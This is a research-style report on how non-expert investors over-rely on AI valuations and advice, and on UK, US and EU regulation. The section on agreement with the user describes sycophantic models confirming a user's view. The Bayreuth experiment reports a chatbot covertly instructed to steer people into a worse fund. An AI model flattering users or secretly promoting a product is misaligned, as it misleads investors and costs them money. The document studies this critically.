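Other ways of expressing doubt have had mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people can rely less on an AI's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". But in an experiment on choosing healthier ingredients in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), telling people how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure made no significant difference. Both studies concern tasks outside finance. Relying less on an AI is an improvement only if people do so mainly when its answers are wrong.

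### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how those reasons affect people who do not know the answer. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult trivia questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a prepared AI response, which was right half the time. The response included a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

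| Response | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Participants rated how well the response justified its answer almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). To produce the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was.

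Sources worked better, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

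Investors may also leave links unopened, even though most people in the FCA's survey of young investors understood the need to check them. The links in the trivia experiment were all real and mostly accurate, which users cannot always expect. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI systems invented sources or cited ones that did not support their claims.

Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory responses 70% of the time and with the consistent wrong ones 83% of the time. The researchers did not add the contradictions, so other differences between the questions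 may have contributed to the gap.

Explanations reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment but increased it in the trivia experiment. The difference may be whether the explanation exposed the mistake. A route through a wall shows that the suggestion is wrong, just as the population figures show that "two-thirds" is wrong. When a fluent paragraph contains no visible contradiction, the reader has no sign of the error. In the pension experiment, a short explanation made no detectable difference.

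The same distinction applies to a research note. If a note values a company's shares at $148.2m in total, counts 10m shares and gives a value of $18 a share, a reader can divide the total by the number of shares and see the error. But if the note uses the wrong amount of debt throughout, its figures will still be consistent, and the explanation may only make the mistake more convincing.

### The feeling that the AI's ability is one's own

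People may also check less if they overestimate how well they understand an analysis. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, tested whether conversing with an AI leads people reading financial information to overestimate their understanding. In the first of three experiments, 264 accounting students read earnings reports from two invented clothing companies and answered questions about them. One group typed questions to a chatbot called FinGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and displayed its answers word by word. Another group saw the same questions and nearly identical answers as fixed text. A third group worked without AI.

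The students then rated, on a scale from 1 to 11, how well they could analyse another company's report without help, and took a ten-question quiz on the two companies.

| Group | Rating of own ability (out of 11) | Quiz score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 6.69 | 6.05 |
| Fixed AI text | 6.22 | 6.65 |
| No AI | 6.11 | 4.62 |

The students who used the chatbot rated themselves highest, but those who read the fixed text scored higher on the quiz. Croom attributes this to people feeling in control when they type questions and watch the answers appear, which makes it harder to tell their own ability from the tool's. The chatbot group did report feeling more in control of the answers. They may also have remembered how to get the information instead of the information itself.

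The difference in quiz scores is stronger evidence than the difference in self-ratings. For the ratings, Croom used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and make a result easier to call significant. With the more common two-tailed test, the difference between the chatbot and the fixed text would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. In a second experiment, 120 students all typed their own questions, but some used a slower, less conversational version of the tool. The difference in ratings was similar and narrowly missed significance even with a one-tailed test.

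A third experiment asked 389 people with investing experience whether they would buy shares in one of the companies. When the questions required several steps of analysis, people who used the chatbot felt more able to judge the investment than those who read fixed text (8.5 against 7.9 out of 11). When the questions only asked for a figure from the report, the two groups did not reliably differ. Croom had also predicted that the chatbot would increase willingness to invest by a larger amount after the harder questions than after the simpler ones, but it did not.

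A further analysis linked the chatbot to people's higher opinion of their own ability, and that opinion to greater willingness to invest. This is weaker evidence, because Croom could not randomly assign people's opinions of themselves. Participants also rated their ability after saying how willing they were to invest, so liking the shares may have made them feel more capable.

These experiments support using fixed text, but with fixed text readers lose the benefits of a real conversation, such as asking about something the first answer left out. Croom removed much of that benefit from the comparison by keeping the information the same in both versions. Both AI groups did much better on the quiz than students without AI, so the results are no reason to avoid the tool.

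In Croom's experiments, FinGPT gave accurate information, and Croom did not test whether overconfident users accept more wrong answers. Overconfidence could plausibly lead to over-reliance, because someone who thinks she has understood a valuation sees less need to check it.

### Agreement with what the user already believes

AI models can also reinforce a user's existing mistake through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a feedback loop in which the model's agreement strengthens the user's belief and discourages further checking.

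Valuations are open to this because a model can agree with the user without stating anything false. At $16, shares in the invented company from the first section looked overpriced at a 9% discount rate and underpriced at 8%. The model can confirm either opinion by choosing 8% for a user who calls the shares a bargain and 9% for one who calls them overpriced, and each user sees only one of the two answers.

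The trivia experiment gives some indirect evidence about how people respond to answers that fit what they already think. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in an earlier test, so the wrong answer was often the popular one. When the response gave only an answer, participants agreed with it 78% of the time if it was wrong and 67% if it was right. They were also more confident when it was wrong and spent less time on the question (about 53 seconds, compared with 63 when it was right).

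The researchers had prepared the responses in advance and the AI had no information about the participants, so this was not sycophancy. But the result suggests that people scrutinize a wrong answer less when it seems plausible from the start, and a sycophantic model would produce such answers more often. Neither the feedback-loop argument nor the trivia experiment shows how often current models change their answers to match an investor's opinion, or how much money investors lose as a result. An investor can at least avoid including an opinion in the question, for example by asking what a share is worth instead of why it is cheap.

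### Making people think before they see the answer

Most of the changes described so far alter what the AI shows. Cognitive forcing instead interrupts users and makes them think before they continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or required pause can stop people from acting on their first impression. With AI advice, the best-known form makes users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's.

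*To Trust or to Think* reports the experiment that established this approach for AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. An AI suggested swaps and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. A comparison group had no AI.

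| Named the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who accepted its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. People without AI still did much better on those meals, so forcing did not remove the harm from bad advice. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the results do not show that answering first works better than a short wait.

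Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals, which suggests that people lost some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing thus gained 19 percentage points on meals where the AI was wrong and lost about five where it was right. If those effects stayed the same for other AI systems, forcing would help overall only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time:

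5 ÷ (5 + 19) = 21%

This rough calculation comes from one experiment outside finance, but it shows why the same interruption might help with a complex valuation but do harm on a simple sum that the AI nearly always gets right.

Users also found the forcing versions more complex. People tended to perform worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A company that chose its design based on customer preference could therefore end up with one that encourages over-reliance.

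Later research has not found a form of forcing that works reliably. Everyone in the experiment by Bo and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's advice, but those who received it in its ordinary form still followed bad advice on the logic questions 56% of the time. Leaving out the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the AI's reasoning, reduced this to 37%. But they also took significantly longer, and on the jar questions the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%.

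AI agents often show a plan before they start work, which gives users an earlier chance to notice a misunderstanding. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of making people examine such plans. The 214 participants reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would change if a key step were different, and some did both or neither.

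People prompted to question the assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and people prompted with the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from people who received no prompt. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that questioning assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions prompt was linked to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants rated the two prompts together more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not make them reliably better at spotting errors.

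Questions designed to make users reason about an AI's answer may work better. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which such questions helped users recognise flawed claims. The wording of the question and the task may matter more than the interruption itself.

A non-expert investor's first estimate of a company's value may be little more than a guess. Participants in the pension experiment and the US forecast experiments also gave their own answers first, and they still moved towards the advice. Committing to an answer first is more likely to help on matters the investor knows better than the AI does, such as what she asked it to calculate, when she will need the money and how much she could afford to lose. She can write these down before opening the AI's analysis and then compare the two, although none of these experiments tested this approach.

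## What can unchecked AI analysis cost an investor, and who bears the loss?

Whether a wrong valuation costs an investor money depends on the share price. Suppose an AI tool values the invented company from the first section but overlooks its $40m of debt. It adds the $10m of cash to the $178.2m business and arrives at $18.82 a share, when the right figure on the same assumptions is $14.82. An investor using either figure would buy at $12 and decline at $20, so the error changes the decision only when the price lies between the two values. At $16, for example, an investor who buys 500 shares pays $8,000 for a stake worth $7,410, overpaying by $590.

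No account statement will show that $590. By the time she sells, the price will have moved for many other reasons, so she may never connect a disappointing return with the missing debt. The opposite error is even harder to notice, because if the tool undervalues a share and she decides not to buy it, she only misses out on a gain.

Even when all its figures are right, advice can also lead to a loss by changing how much risk someone takes. The two AI recommendations in the pension experiment put 60% and 20% of the money into the riskiest products. If those products fell by 30%, a $100,000 pension pot would lose $18,000 under the first recommendation and $6,000 under the second. Someone 20 years from retirement might recover from either loss, but someone retiring next year might not.

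Frequent suggestions to trade could reduce returns too, because trading costs money. If buying and later selling an investment costs 0.5% of its value, an investor who replaces her whole portfolio six times a year pays 3% a year, or half of a 6% return. Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. The study gives an idea of what frequent trading costs, but the households traded without AI, so it doesn't show how much more people trade when a chatbot prompts them.

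### What a higher fee costs

Fees cause the most predictable losses, since investors pay them whether the market rises or falls. If an investment earns 6% a year before costs, its value after 30 years is:

final value = starting amount × (1 + 0.06 − yearly fee)^30

With a 0.2% fee, $10,000 grows to about $54,300, compared with about $37,500 with a 1.5% fee. The fees differ by only $130 in the first year, but the final balances differ by about $16,800 because the fee applies to a growing balance and money spent on fees can no longer earn a return.

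An AI tool that steers an investor into the more expensive of two similar funds can cost them more than a single bad share purchase, and they may never notice because each year's statement could still show a gain.

### Can a chatbot steer people into a worse fund?

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) report an online experiment run at the University of Bayreuth in April and May 2026. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how many units to put into an index fund each period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest.

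They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the fund at the end. Provider B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3% at the end. What a participant received from the fund was:

final value = (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both providers, so only the fees decide which one is better. The table leaves market growth out.

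| Units invested each period | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 |

Provider A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 units a period, and Provider B for anyone who invests 67 or more. The worse provider pays less in every possible market, so an investor's attitude to risk can't be a reason to prefer it. One choice is therefore clearly wrong, which was not the case in the pension experiment.

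One group of 300 people chose without advice. Another 1,200 exchanged messages with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed it to promote one randomly chosen provider, without supplying any arguments or telling participants about the instruction. Half of them saw a neutral chatbot, and the other half saw one that supposedly came from their bank. The second half knew that their choice would determine whether another participant, who played the bank, received a bonus, but not which choice would trigger it.

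A further 800 people received advice from a person, who earned £2.50 if the participant chose a particular provider. For 200 of them, that person reported working as a financial adviser. Without advice, 64% of participants chose the better provider. The table shows the share who did so with advice.

| Source of advice | When it promoted the better provider | When it promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
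| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 35% |
| Untrained person | 80% | 49% |
| Professional adviser | 82% | 38% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by about 29 points when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot had more influence than untrained people in both directions, by 10 and 14 points. The chatbots appeared slightly more persuasive than the professionals, but there were too few professionals for a firm conclusion.

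When the researchers asked the same model to find the better provider without promoting either, it was right in 99% of 1,000 cases, so the bad advice did not come from a lack of ability. A user who had tested the chatbot on ordinary financial questions and found it competent would have had no warning of the bad advice.

Telling people about the bank's interest made no reliable difference. They knew someone might profit from their choice, but not which provider the chatbot had reason to favour, so they could not tell good advice from bad. Participants were a little less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse provider (3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08), but the gap was too small to help an individual user spot bad advice.

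The results differed greatly between people who invested large and small amounts. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 88% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48% did so when a chatbot promoted the worse one, even though this group had higher financial literacy on average. Among those who invested less, only 28% chose the better provider without advice, perhaps because they looked for the lower percentage fee and ignored the purchase fee. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better provider, 74% of this group chose it. People in this group who ignored that advice would usually have chosen the worse provider, so relying too little on the chatbot also led to worse choices.

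Under the experiment's rules, choosing the worse provider cost a participant less than 10 pence on average, so people had little reason to work through the fees. The funds were fictional, and participants chose only once. The researchers also wrote the chatbot's instructions, so the experiment measures how well a biased chatbot can persuade, not how often real chatbots are biased.

Some evidence suggests that commercial interests can influence AI recommendations. Greubel and colleagues cite work by Salvi and colleagues (2026), in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often and a clear sponsorship label did not significantly reduce the effect. They also cite tests by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which commercial incentives led AI models to favour more expensive sponsored products. Human advisers have the same problem. Greubel and colleagues cite a study of Indian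 life insurance in which agents working for commission recommended products that were worse than the alternatives in every respect.

### Losses on record

It is hard to confirm that an investor lost money because she trusted an AI analysis. She knows how much her shares have fallen, but not whether the analysis was wrong or the company was unlucky. Her conversation with the chatbot is usually private. In the UK, users of general-purpose chatbots also have no formal route to compensation, so official complaint figures are unlikely to reflect how common such losses are.

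Zillow, a US property website, used an algorithm to help set the prices at which it bought homes for resale. In November 2021, it announced that it would close this business. It had written down its homes by about $304m in a single quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. The case shows how valuation errors can lead a company to pay the wrong price across thousands of purchases. However, the algorithm was older than today's chatbots, and it was not the only cause of the loss. House prices were unusually hard to predict at the time, and Zillow was trying to expand quickly.

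A spreadsheet mistake from 2008 shows how a small error can spread without any AI. Barclays was buying much of the US business of Lehman Brothers, the bankrupt investment bank, and had to give the court a list of the contracts it would take over. The spreadsheet for this list also had hidden rows containing 179 contracts that Barclays did not want. Hours before the deadline, a junior lawyer at Barclays' law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, reformatted the file and converted it to a PDF. The hidden rows reappeared, so the list sent to the court included the 179 contracts. The firm noticed only after the court had approved the sale, and had to ask the court to remove them.

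The decision to leave the contracts out was recorded only in the file's formatting, which the conversion removed. Nobody had misjudged the contracts, and the finished list showed later readers no sign of the error. An AI agent that turns a spreadsheet into a research note could make a similar mistake, for example by dropping a warning that a profit figure excludes one division, and the reader would have no sign that the figure was incomplete.

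### When many investors use the same model

Investors who rely on the same AI model can all make the same mistake, whereas their mistakes used to differ. Suppose 1,000 investors each have a 10% chance of overvaluing a company. If their errors are unrelated, about 100 will overvalue it, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If they all rely on one AI model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 90% chance that none will overvalue it and a 10% chance that all 1,000 will. The average number of errors is the same, but when all 1,000 overvalue the company, they may try to buy at once and push up the price. If they later try to sell together, each will get less because the others are selling too.

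Some evidence on AI-built spreadsheets makes shared errors plausible. For example, seven agents gave the same wrong answer in the task that modelled a company day by day. But AI advice also varies, as it did in the pension experiment, and similar advice isn't necessarily harmful. If a chatbot tells everyone to hold a broad index fund, each person's money is spread over hundreds of companies.

Regulators have warned about the risk but have not measured it among private investors. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the FCA on AI in retail finance, warns that shared reliance on similar models and data could lead to herding and create common points of failure. It adds that if enough people let AI agents manage their savings, those agents could move money continuously between accounts and affect prices and products.

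The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that common models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike and so intensify a market crisis. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms using similar models might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress.

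The available figures mostly measure how widely firms use AI. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 respondents to an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA used it, up from 75% in 2024, although the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Widespread use makes shared errors possible, but their likelihood also depends on how many firms use the same models, how similar the models' answers are, and whether anyone checks the answers before trading.

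### Who is responsible in the UK

Who bears the loss from a wrong recommendation can depend on where it came from. A regulated firm that gives personal investment advice needs authorisation, must check that the advice suits the client, and must keep records. The client can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the advice was unsuitable, though a fall in the market alone is not enough. *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026), from the law firm Hassans, points out that a chatbot can ask the same questions about income, age and risk and give much the same answer without any of these duties.

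| Source of the advice | Does the FCA regulate it? | Who is responsible for it? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | No | For most purposes, nobody |
| Tool built specifically to give financial advice | Probably | The firm that provides it |
| Bank or adviser that uses AI | Yes | The bank or adviser, even if another company supplied the AI |

In the FCA's survey of young investors, 44% wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% expected compensation from the ombudsman or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if AI advice went wrong.

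In the FCA's larger survey, only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose chatbot gave them bad advice about investment options.

| Answer | All consumers | People who use AI for personal finance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: no formal route | 40% | 39% |
| At least one route that does not exist | 21% | 41% |
| Don't know | 39% | 20% |

People who used AI for their finances were no more likely than non-users to know the right answer, but they were less likely to say they did not know and about twice as likely to believe in a protection that does not exist. The survey cannot show whether using AI caused this belief or whether people who felt protected were more willing to use AI.

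In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a solicitor questions the FCA's position that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice, but acknowledges "genuine legal complications". One is that UK financial rules generally apply to activities carried on "by way of business". It is unclear whether the provider of a general-purpose chatbot is in the business of giving financial advice when a user asks about a pension.

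### The Mills Review and what followed

Mills published the review on 6 July 2026 and concluded that the UK's existing framework was broadly sound. The first recommendation was that the FCA consider examining, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to extend regulation, or leave the rules as they are. For the longer term, Mills recommended that the FCA consider seeking stronger powers.

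Extending regulation to chatbots could also harm consumers. Hassans argues that regulating every general-purpose model would probably result in models that refuse questions about money. According to Mills, only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and about £300bn sits in low-interest accounts. If chatbots stopped answering, some people would avoid bad advice, but others would lose their only help and might leave their savings where they earn very little.

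The FCA has so far chosen not to ask for more powers. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that the boundary of regulation might eventually need to move, but that the FCA would first use its existing powers in full, according to The Legal 500. Nine days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments said the regulator would not call for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

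Instead, the FCA wants providers of general-purpose AI tools to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice. It has set no deadline, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). A disclaimer could correct the belief that compensation is available. It is less likely to stop people from following bad advice, since general warnings gave little protection in the flight simulator and telling people about the bank's interest did not help them in the Bayreuth experiment.

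Regulation is stricter for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, gives guidance to companies that plan to offer them. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* explains that the FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Companies may need authorisation for such services, and calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that the FCA also told consumers to find out what protection they have, if any, before using an agent.

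### The United States and the European Union

US rules also depend on who gives the advice. In June 2024, FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, including tools firms buy from other companies. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, added a section on generative AI that covers invented information and AI agents acting without human approval. This guidance applies to FINRA's member firms, so it doesn't protect someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a valuation and then places the order herself.

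A US broker who recommends an investment to a private customer must also follow Regulation Best Interest. Greubel and colleagues explain that disclosing a conflict is not enough to satisfy this rule, because the broker must also consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. Recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in the customer's best interest. A broker's chatbot that promoted the worse fund in the Bayreuth experiment would therefore be hard to defend under this rule.

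In the EU, a chatbot that uses someone's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice under MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services. A firm covered by that law must assess whether its advice is suitable and manage its conflicts of interest, even when it uses AI. As an extra safeguard, Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a product that always pays less after costs than another with the same benefits, unless it can document a reason specific to the client.

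The EU's AI Act names automation bias, but the provision that does so would not usually cover tools such as a chatbot that values shares. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and those responsible for oversight must be able to stay aware of the bias. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but does not expressly include personal investment advice.

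Even for a high-risk system, Article 14 concerns the people an organisation assigns to supervise it, such as bank staff reviewing credit decisions. A private investor using a chatbot at home has no such supervisor. Article 50 generally requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not whether someone has instructed the system to favour a particular product.

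## Can non-experts find the errors, alone or with a second AI?

A bank can assign staff to supervise its AI system, but a private investor must find the errors herself or ask another AI to look for them. In either case, an important measure is the miss rate, the share of errors that the checker fails to flag. If a valuation contains ten errors and the checker flags six, the miss rate is 40%. A checker can also raise false alarms by flagging correct items.

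### Business professionals who knew there were mistakes

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested non-experts directly, though in marketing rather than finance. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least monthly, but none had worked in programming or data science. They reviewed an AI's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented TV company. For each question, Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, wrote and ran code, then described its methods and results in plain English. Participants saw only the description, which the researchers had edited where necessary to match the code.

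The conditions encouraged careful checking. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Only one of the ten noticed many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Virk and Liu give counts for individual flaws but no overall detection rate.

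| What the AI had to do | Flaw in its answer | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored seasonal effects such as holidays | A minority |
| Adjust marketing and other factors to maximise sales | It considered only levels the company had used before | Nobody |
| Add new variables that help predict sales | It left out useful ones | Nobody |

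A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. Of the 79 flaws in the analysis, 72% involved technical content and 41% required no technical or marketing knowledge to identify, with some flaws in more than one category. Participants made valid technical criticisms, yet most of these marketing professionals didn't notice that an unfamiliar statistical analysis had left out holidays. They noticed incorrect steps more often than missing ones. Some discussed the method in general terms without examining its steps, and others criticised things that were correct.

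Virk and Liu then tested a clearer layout with 18 new participants. Everyone saw the AI's method as separate, labelled steps, and for half the tasks they also saw two alternatives to each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. These groups are so small that the differences could be due to chance, and the steps alone did not substantially help people detect any other flaw.

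The alternatives had mixed effects. On four tasks, people who saw them found by far the most flaws, although these were not directly related to the alternatives. The extra material may have made them think harder. On three other tasks, they found fewer flaws than people who saw only the steps, perhaps because the alternatives were too technical. Some participants recognised when an alternative was better than the AI's choice and others did not, regardless of their professional experience or the time they spent. Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence cannot explain the poor results, given the warnings and the bonus. Some participants seemed to have little interest in the method and wanted charts and recommendations instead.

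These results apply only partly to finance. The pricing flaw resembles the misread instructions that caused many of the errors in AI-built spreadsheets. For example, an investor might ask for a share's value at discount rates from 8% to 10% and get only the value at 9%. She may notice this flaw more easily than the participants noticed theirs, because she wrote the request herself. But the participants were judging work in their own field, whereas a non-expert investor knows little about valuation. They also read descriptions instead of formulas, so the study is better evidence about research notes than about spreadsheets. The study shows that motivated professionals can miss simple flaws, but with 28 people and one old AI model, it cannot show how often investors would.

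### People inspecting spreadsheets

Spreadsheet experiments can measure how many errors people find because researchers usually plant a known number. Panko reports that people found 60% of the errors on average in nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people who worked alone and looked at every formula found a similar share, 50% to 60%. People are much better at writing correct formulas than at finding wrong ones.

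*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which people found 56% of the errors on average. Qualified accountants found slightly more than business students. Experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones, although they worked faster, according to Panko. Non-experts may therefore be able to find many faulty formulas without years of practice, although business students know more about finance than most non-experts.

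Some errors are also harder to find than others. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, by Aurigemma and Panko, describes a 2004 experiment by Anderson in which 65 people with an average of 6.8 years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. They found only 37% of the errors. Of the participants, 58% noticed a formula that left out a variable, 32% noticed a typing mistake in the data, and 6% noticed a faulty lookup formula.

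Panko warns that omissions are especially hard to detect when they result from misunderstanding the problem. The 58% result is consistent with this, because a reader can see when a formula leaves out a variable that appears elsewhere on the sheet. But to notice that a valuation never mentions a company's pension debts, the reader has to know that they should be there.

People find more spreadsheet errors in groups than alone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) calculates that three people who combined their separate findings would have corrected 81% of the errors. In an earlier experiment by Panko, real groups of three found 83%, and the whole gain over working alone came from combining what each person had already found.

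These gains are smaller than they would be if people missed errors independently, because people tend to miss the same difficult ones. If three people each missed 40% of errors at random, together they would find about 94% (1 − 0.4³). Suppose instead that half the errors are easy, with a 90% chance that any one person finds them, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. One person still finds 60% on average, but three people together find about 83%, because they find nearly all the easy errors and only 66% of the hard ones (1 − 0.7³).

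A thorough inspection also takes a long time. Aurigemma and Panko report that software teams inspect only about 100 lines of code per session because people find fewer errors in longer sessions. A commercial spreadsheet inspection takes three to five people about 50 hours each. A non-expert could inspect the dozen or so different formulas in the small valuation from the first section, but not an AI-built workbook with nested formulas in roughly 150,000 cells.

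### An AI judge that had the solution

An AI can read a large workbook much faster than a person. In MBABench-2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded workbooks built by AI agents on criteria such as clear labels and traceable assumptions. To test its grading, Poeltl and colleagues had experts grade 12 of the workbooks. The AI agreed with the experts on 96.4% of 1,152 verdicts.

Most of the criteria were satisfied, which makes high agreement easier. The published percentages imply that the experts found about 220 violations. A judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with them about 81% of the time. The AI judge missed 11.1% of the violations, or roughly 25, and raised about 17 false alarms. About 92% of the problems it flagged were real violations.

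An investor should not expect such a low miss rate from an ordinary chatbot, because the judge received the correct solution for every workbook, as well as the original file with the instructions and assumptions. An investor who needs an AI to check a valuation would not have the correct solution. The judge also did not grade the final valuations, so the 11.1% miss rate covers only departures from good modelling practice.

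The judge missed 3.4% of the errors that experts had planted, compared with 11.1% of those in the agents' real work. The planted errors may have been easier to find, but the judge also checked only one criterion at a time in that test. When the researchers ran the judge three times on each of 90 workbooks, it gave the same verdict all three times on 90% of the criteria, so a user who repeats a check on an unchanged spreadsheet may get a different answer.

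### AI models without the solution

In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave 20 AI models a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet containing 12 planted errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini found two. The average was eight, or 67%, close to the 60% average for people, who were tested on different spreadsheets. The stronger models generally found wrong formulas, but many models missed simpler problems, such as a unit price of 50 instead of 500. The models were inconsistent at noticing profit formulas that left out fixed costs.

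A model with a perfect score on this spreadsheet could still miss subtler errors. Thorne also planted four errors in formulas that classify triangles by the lengths of their sides. No model found the two formulas that returned the wrong side, and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired only one of the four errors, without identifying it as a mistake. These were early results, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Thorne gave each model one attempt at each task and did not report how many false alarms the models raised.

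Two benchmarks from 2026 also gave poor results. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether AI models could find errors in financial documents. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors that a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × share found × share of flags correct ÷ (share found + share of flags correct)

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 48% overall and only 38% on errors of financial reasoning. For comparison, a model that found half the errors, and whose flags were right half the time, would score 50%. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best model on debugging tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed only 12% of them correctly, though it scored 62.5% on making charts. The debugging score understates how often a model would give a useful warning, because the model also had to repair the spreadsheet.

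GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, so current models may find considerably more errors. But these tests give no reason to treat an AI's report of "no errors found" as proof.

### Why a second model can repeat the mistake

A user might ask another company's AI to value the same share and compare the answers. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. But companies train their models on much of the same kind of text, and an ambiguous instruction or a tempting wrong method can mislead different models in the same way. One question in MBABench-2.0 misled seven agents in this way.

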